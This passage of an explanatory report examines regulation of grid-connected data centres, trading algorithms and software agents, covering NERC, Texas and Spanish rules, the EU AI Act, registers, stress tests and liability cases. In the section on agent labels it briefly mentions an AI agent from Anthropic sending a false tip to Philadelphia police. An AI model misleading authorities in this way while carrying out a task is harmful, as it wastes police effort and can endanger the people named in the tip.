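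The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, turned to binding rules on 16 July, six days before the second Virginia event. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) required NERC to file its first standards for data centres and similar sites by 31 December, and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC was already working to the December date. According to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the order meant the schedule was "not optional".

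### Which data centres must register

Sources give two size thresholds because NERC changed its proposal. In April 2026, it proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts (kV) or higher (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers*, 2026). In August, it raised the threshold to 50 MW at 100 kV (Brinckman, *NERC Computational Load Standards*, 2026). The standards passed their final industry ballot in October with the higher threshold (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). The 50 MW threshold still needs FERC's approval, which Brinckman expected in early 2027.

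NERC estimates that data centres will use about 79,500 MW by the end of 2027, and that the 50 MW threshold will cover 86% of this. The other 14%, about 11,300 MW, is roughly three times the load that disconnected in Virginia in July 2026. These smaller sites are spread over many regions, so they are unlikely to all disconnect at once, but a cluster near one faulty line could still disconnect together and disrupt the grid.

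*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the August drafts of the three standards. Owners would have to report the settings that make a site disconnect, update this information at least every 13 months, record what happens during faults and obey grid operators' instructions. The drafts set no minimum ride-through because they leave out technical details that were still changing or might differ between regions.

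A data centre with a counter that disconnects it after three voltage dips could therefore comply with the standards by reporting the counter, and still disconnect after the third dip. The report would still be useful, because if Dominion had known how many megawatts such counters could disconnect, it could have changed how its lines reconnect after a fault.

A national ride-through standard will take longer, as drafting is due to continue into 2027. Meanwhile, PJM, whose region includes northern Virginia, has drafted its own *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026). The September draft also applies to loads from 50 MW at 100 kV. In November, PJM filed ride-through provisions with FERC to prevent a repeat of the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

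### The Texas rule

Texas has had a binding ride-through rule since 1 August 2026. The state counts a site as a large load from 75 MW. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives the minimum time that a large data centre must stay connected at each voltage:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No time limit |
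| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

The Texas rule would have required a data centre to ride through each of the 2024 voltage dips in Virginia, taken one at a time, because each lasted less than half the shortest time in the table.

The rule also requires a site to return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering, because staying connected would do little good if the building then ran on its batteries for hours. Cooling equipment may disconnect during the deepest dips and does not count towards the 90%.

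If a site fails to ride through a disturbance, its owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to write a plan and 180 more to carry it out. The fault could therefore remain for almost a year. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can disconnect the site sooner if it poses an imminent risk.

The rule mostly exempts sites that were operating, or had signed and funded their connection agreements, by 14 November 2025. A site loses the exemption if it later makes a large enough change. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) says that exempt sites may sometimes have to reduce their consumption if they cannot meet the requirements. This compromise is reasonable because replacing equipment in a working data centre is expensive, but it leaves most of the existing risk in place.

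Industrial customers and cryptocurrency miners argued that ERCOT had no authority to set requirements for customers, and some companies said the rule was unlawfully retroactive. Bigbee (2026), in *NOGRR Comments*, rejected both arguments on ERCOT's behalf. Others doubted that suitable equipment was available. The state's utility commission approved the rule anyway, though E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reported that opponents might sue. If the rule survives, it could spread beyond Texas. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that a draft NERC white paper recommends it as a baseline for NERC's entire area.

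### Spain after the blackout

Spain already had ride-through rules but enforced them poorly, so the expert panel's recommendations deal largely with day-to-day operation. The panel called for stronger operating practices, closer grid monitoring, and more coordination and data exchange between grid operators and power plants. It also said that regulation must keep up with changes in the power system. The recommendations do not bind any company until national authorities turn them into rules.

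Spain's most important change is the new version of Procedure 7.4, which lets renewable plants control voltage. A royal decree of November 2025 also addressed the lack of enforcement by requiring CNMC, the Spanish regulator, to report regularly on whether plants meet their voltage-control duties. Meanwhile, Red Eléctrica has kept more gas-fired power stations running to control voltage, and electricity customers pay for it.

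### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that protects people or property, or endangers them if it fails, such as an AI system that monitors water pressure to prevent burst pipes. A system that only forecasts electricity prices would probably not count, even if thousands of batteries charged and discharged according to its forecasts.

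The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it accurate and robust, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

The Act would not have covered most of the failures described so far, because it excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. That leaves out Spain's overvoltage relays, Virginia's dip counters and the AWS program that deleted DynamoDB's address. Share trading is not on the Act's high-risk list. Decisions about public benefits are on it, but Robodebt's averaging formula was too simple to count as AI.

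### Proposals for wider controls

A register of trading algorithms would show regulators which accounts use similar programs. Under rules India's securities regulator issued in 2025, people who write their own trading programs must register them with the exchange, through their broker, if the programs send orders faster than a set rate. The 100,000 agents in the earlier example could each stay below that rate and still sell together.

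In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed to register more automated traders and make them keep their source code available to the government without a subpoena. Firms objected that a leak would give away their most valuable secret, and the CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020. A register that listed only each program's AI supplier and main risk limits would reveal much less, and could still show where many traders were likely to sell at the same moment.

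A licence would go further by requiring approval before use. An examiner might well have rejected the 2010 program that sold E-minis regardless of price. But firms update their software constantly, so they would have to either wait for approval of each update or run unexamined versions. Approving programs one at a time would also miss harm that arises when programs interact, since each of the two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs was harmless alone.

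Regulators could use a joint stress test to look for collisions between many firms' AI models. They would give the models the same bad news, add up the resulting trades, calculate the new prices and run the models again at those prices. The Bank of England did something similar with people in an exercise that ended in 2024. About 50 financial firms described how they would respond to a market shock, then responded again after the Bank had combined their answers. A test of software could run for hundreds of rounds, but firms would have to give the regulator access to their models, and the results could be out of date after the next update. Firms might also adjust their models to pass the same test, which would make the models more alike.

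Limiting how many firms can use the same supplier would reduce the damage from one supplier's mistake. EU financial supervisors can already inspect technology suppliers they designate as critical, but they do not cap the number of banks that use one. The main objection to a cap is that some firms would have to use a worse product. If the best model is wrong in 1% of decisions and the second best in 2%, making half the firms switch would raise the average error rate from 1% to 1.5%, but a faulty update could affect only half as many firms. This is worthwhile only if simultaneous failures do much more harm than scattered ones. A cap also achieves little if both groups of firms follow the same risk rules, as Kohli's simulations showed.

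No single organisation can supervise an agent that acts across several, so such agents need a different kind of control. An agent could carry a digital label showing who runs it and what that person has authorised, and the receiving website could refuse certain requests or limit their number. Such a label would have let the Philadelphia police see at once that Anthropic's software had sent the false tip. The drawbacks are the cost to small websites and the loss of privacy, particularly on a tip line that promises anonymity. An operator could also remove the label, so labels are better suited to dealing with accidents than with fraud.

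### Who pays when programs do what they were set to do

A Singapore court has ruled on who bears the loss when trading programs produce an absurd price. In April 2017 the crypto exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which then stopped placing orders. With few orders left, the exchange's software liquidated two customers' positions by buying ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was available.

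The seller was B2C2, a trading firm. It had set its program to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the normal price, when market data was missing. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake and therefore not binding. A majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Programs have no knowledge, so the court considered what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had chosen the price as a precaution and did not know that anyone would pay it by mistake. Under Quoine's terms, completed trades were irreversible, so it broke its contract by reversing them.

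Quoine had made a mistake with its passwords, but the two customers had broken no rule, and both the liquidation software and B2C2's program did what their owners had set them to do. The court could settle the dispute without deciding which party or program had caused the price, because a contract set out who could cancel a trade. The court's reasoning is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because its developer cannot work out in advance what price it will quote.

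People who lose power in a blackout have no contract with the data centres that disconnected. They would usually have to prove that a particular owner was careless and that this carelessness caused their loss. Suppose 40 data centres of 75 MW each disconnect after the same fault, and the grid could have survived losing at most 2,000 MW. If any one of them had stayed connected, the grid would still have lost 2,925 MW, so each owner could truthfully say that its own equipment made no difference.

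Courts have sometimes allowed claims despite this problem. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken sue several manufacturers, although she could not show which one had made the pills. Each could be liable according to its share of the market. A court could in principle divide the cost of a blackout similarly, among owners by the megawatts each disconnected, but it would first have to find that disconnecting was wrongful. A ride-through rule like the one in Texas makes that easier by giving the court a written standard for judging the owner. It may also protect an owner who met the standard but still disconnected.

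New EU rules on defective products let people claim compensation in some cases without proving carelessness. The rules explicitly include software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data caused by a defect, but not for purely financial losses, such as those from a market crash. They must still show that the product was defective, which would be difficult for the million car chargers that start at 00:30, since each one works as its owner expects.
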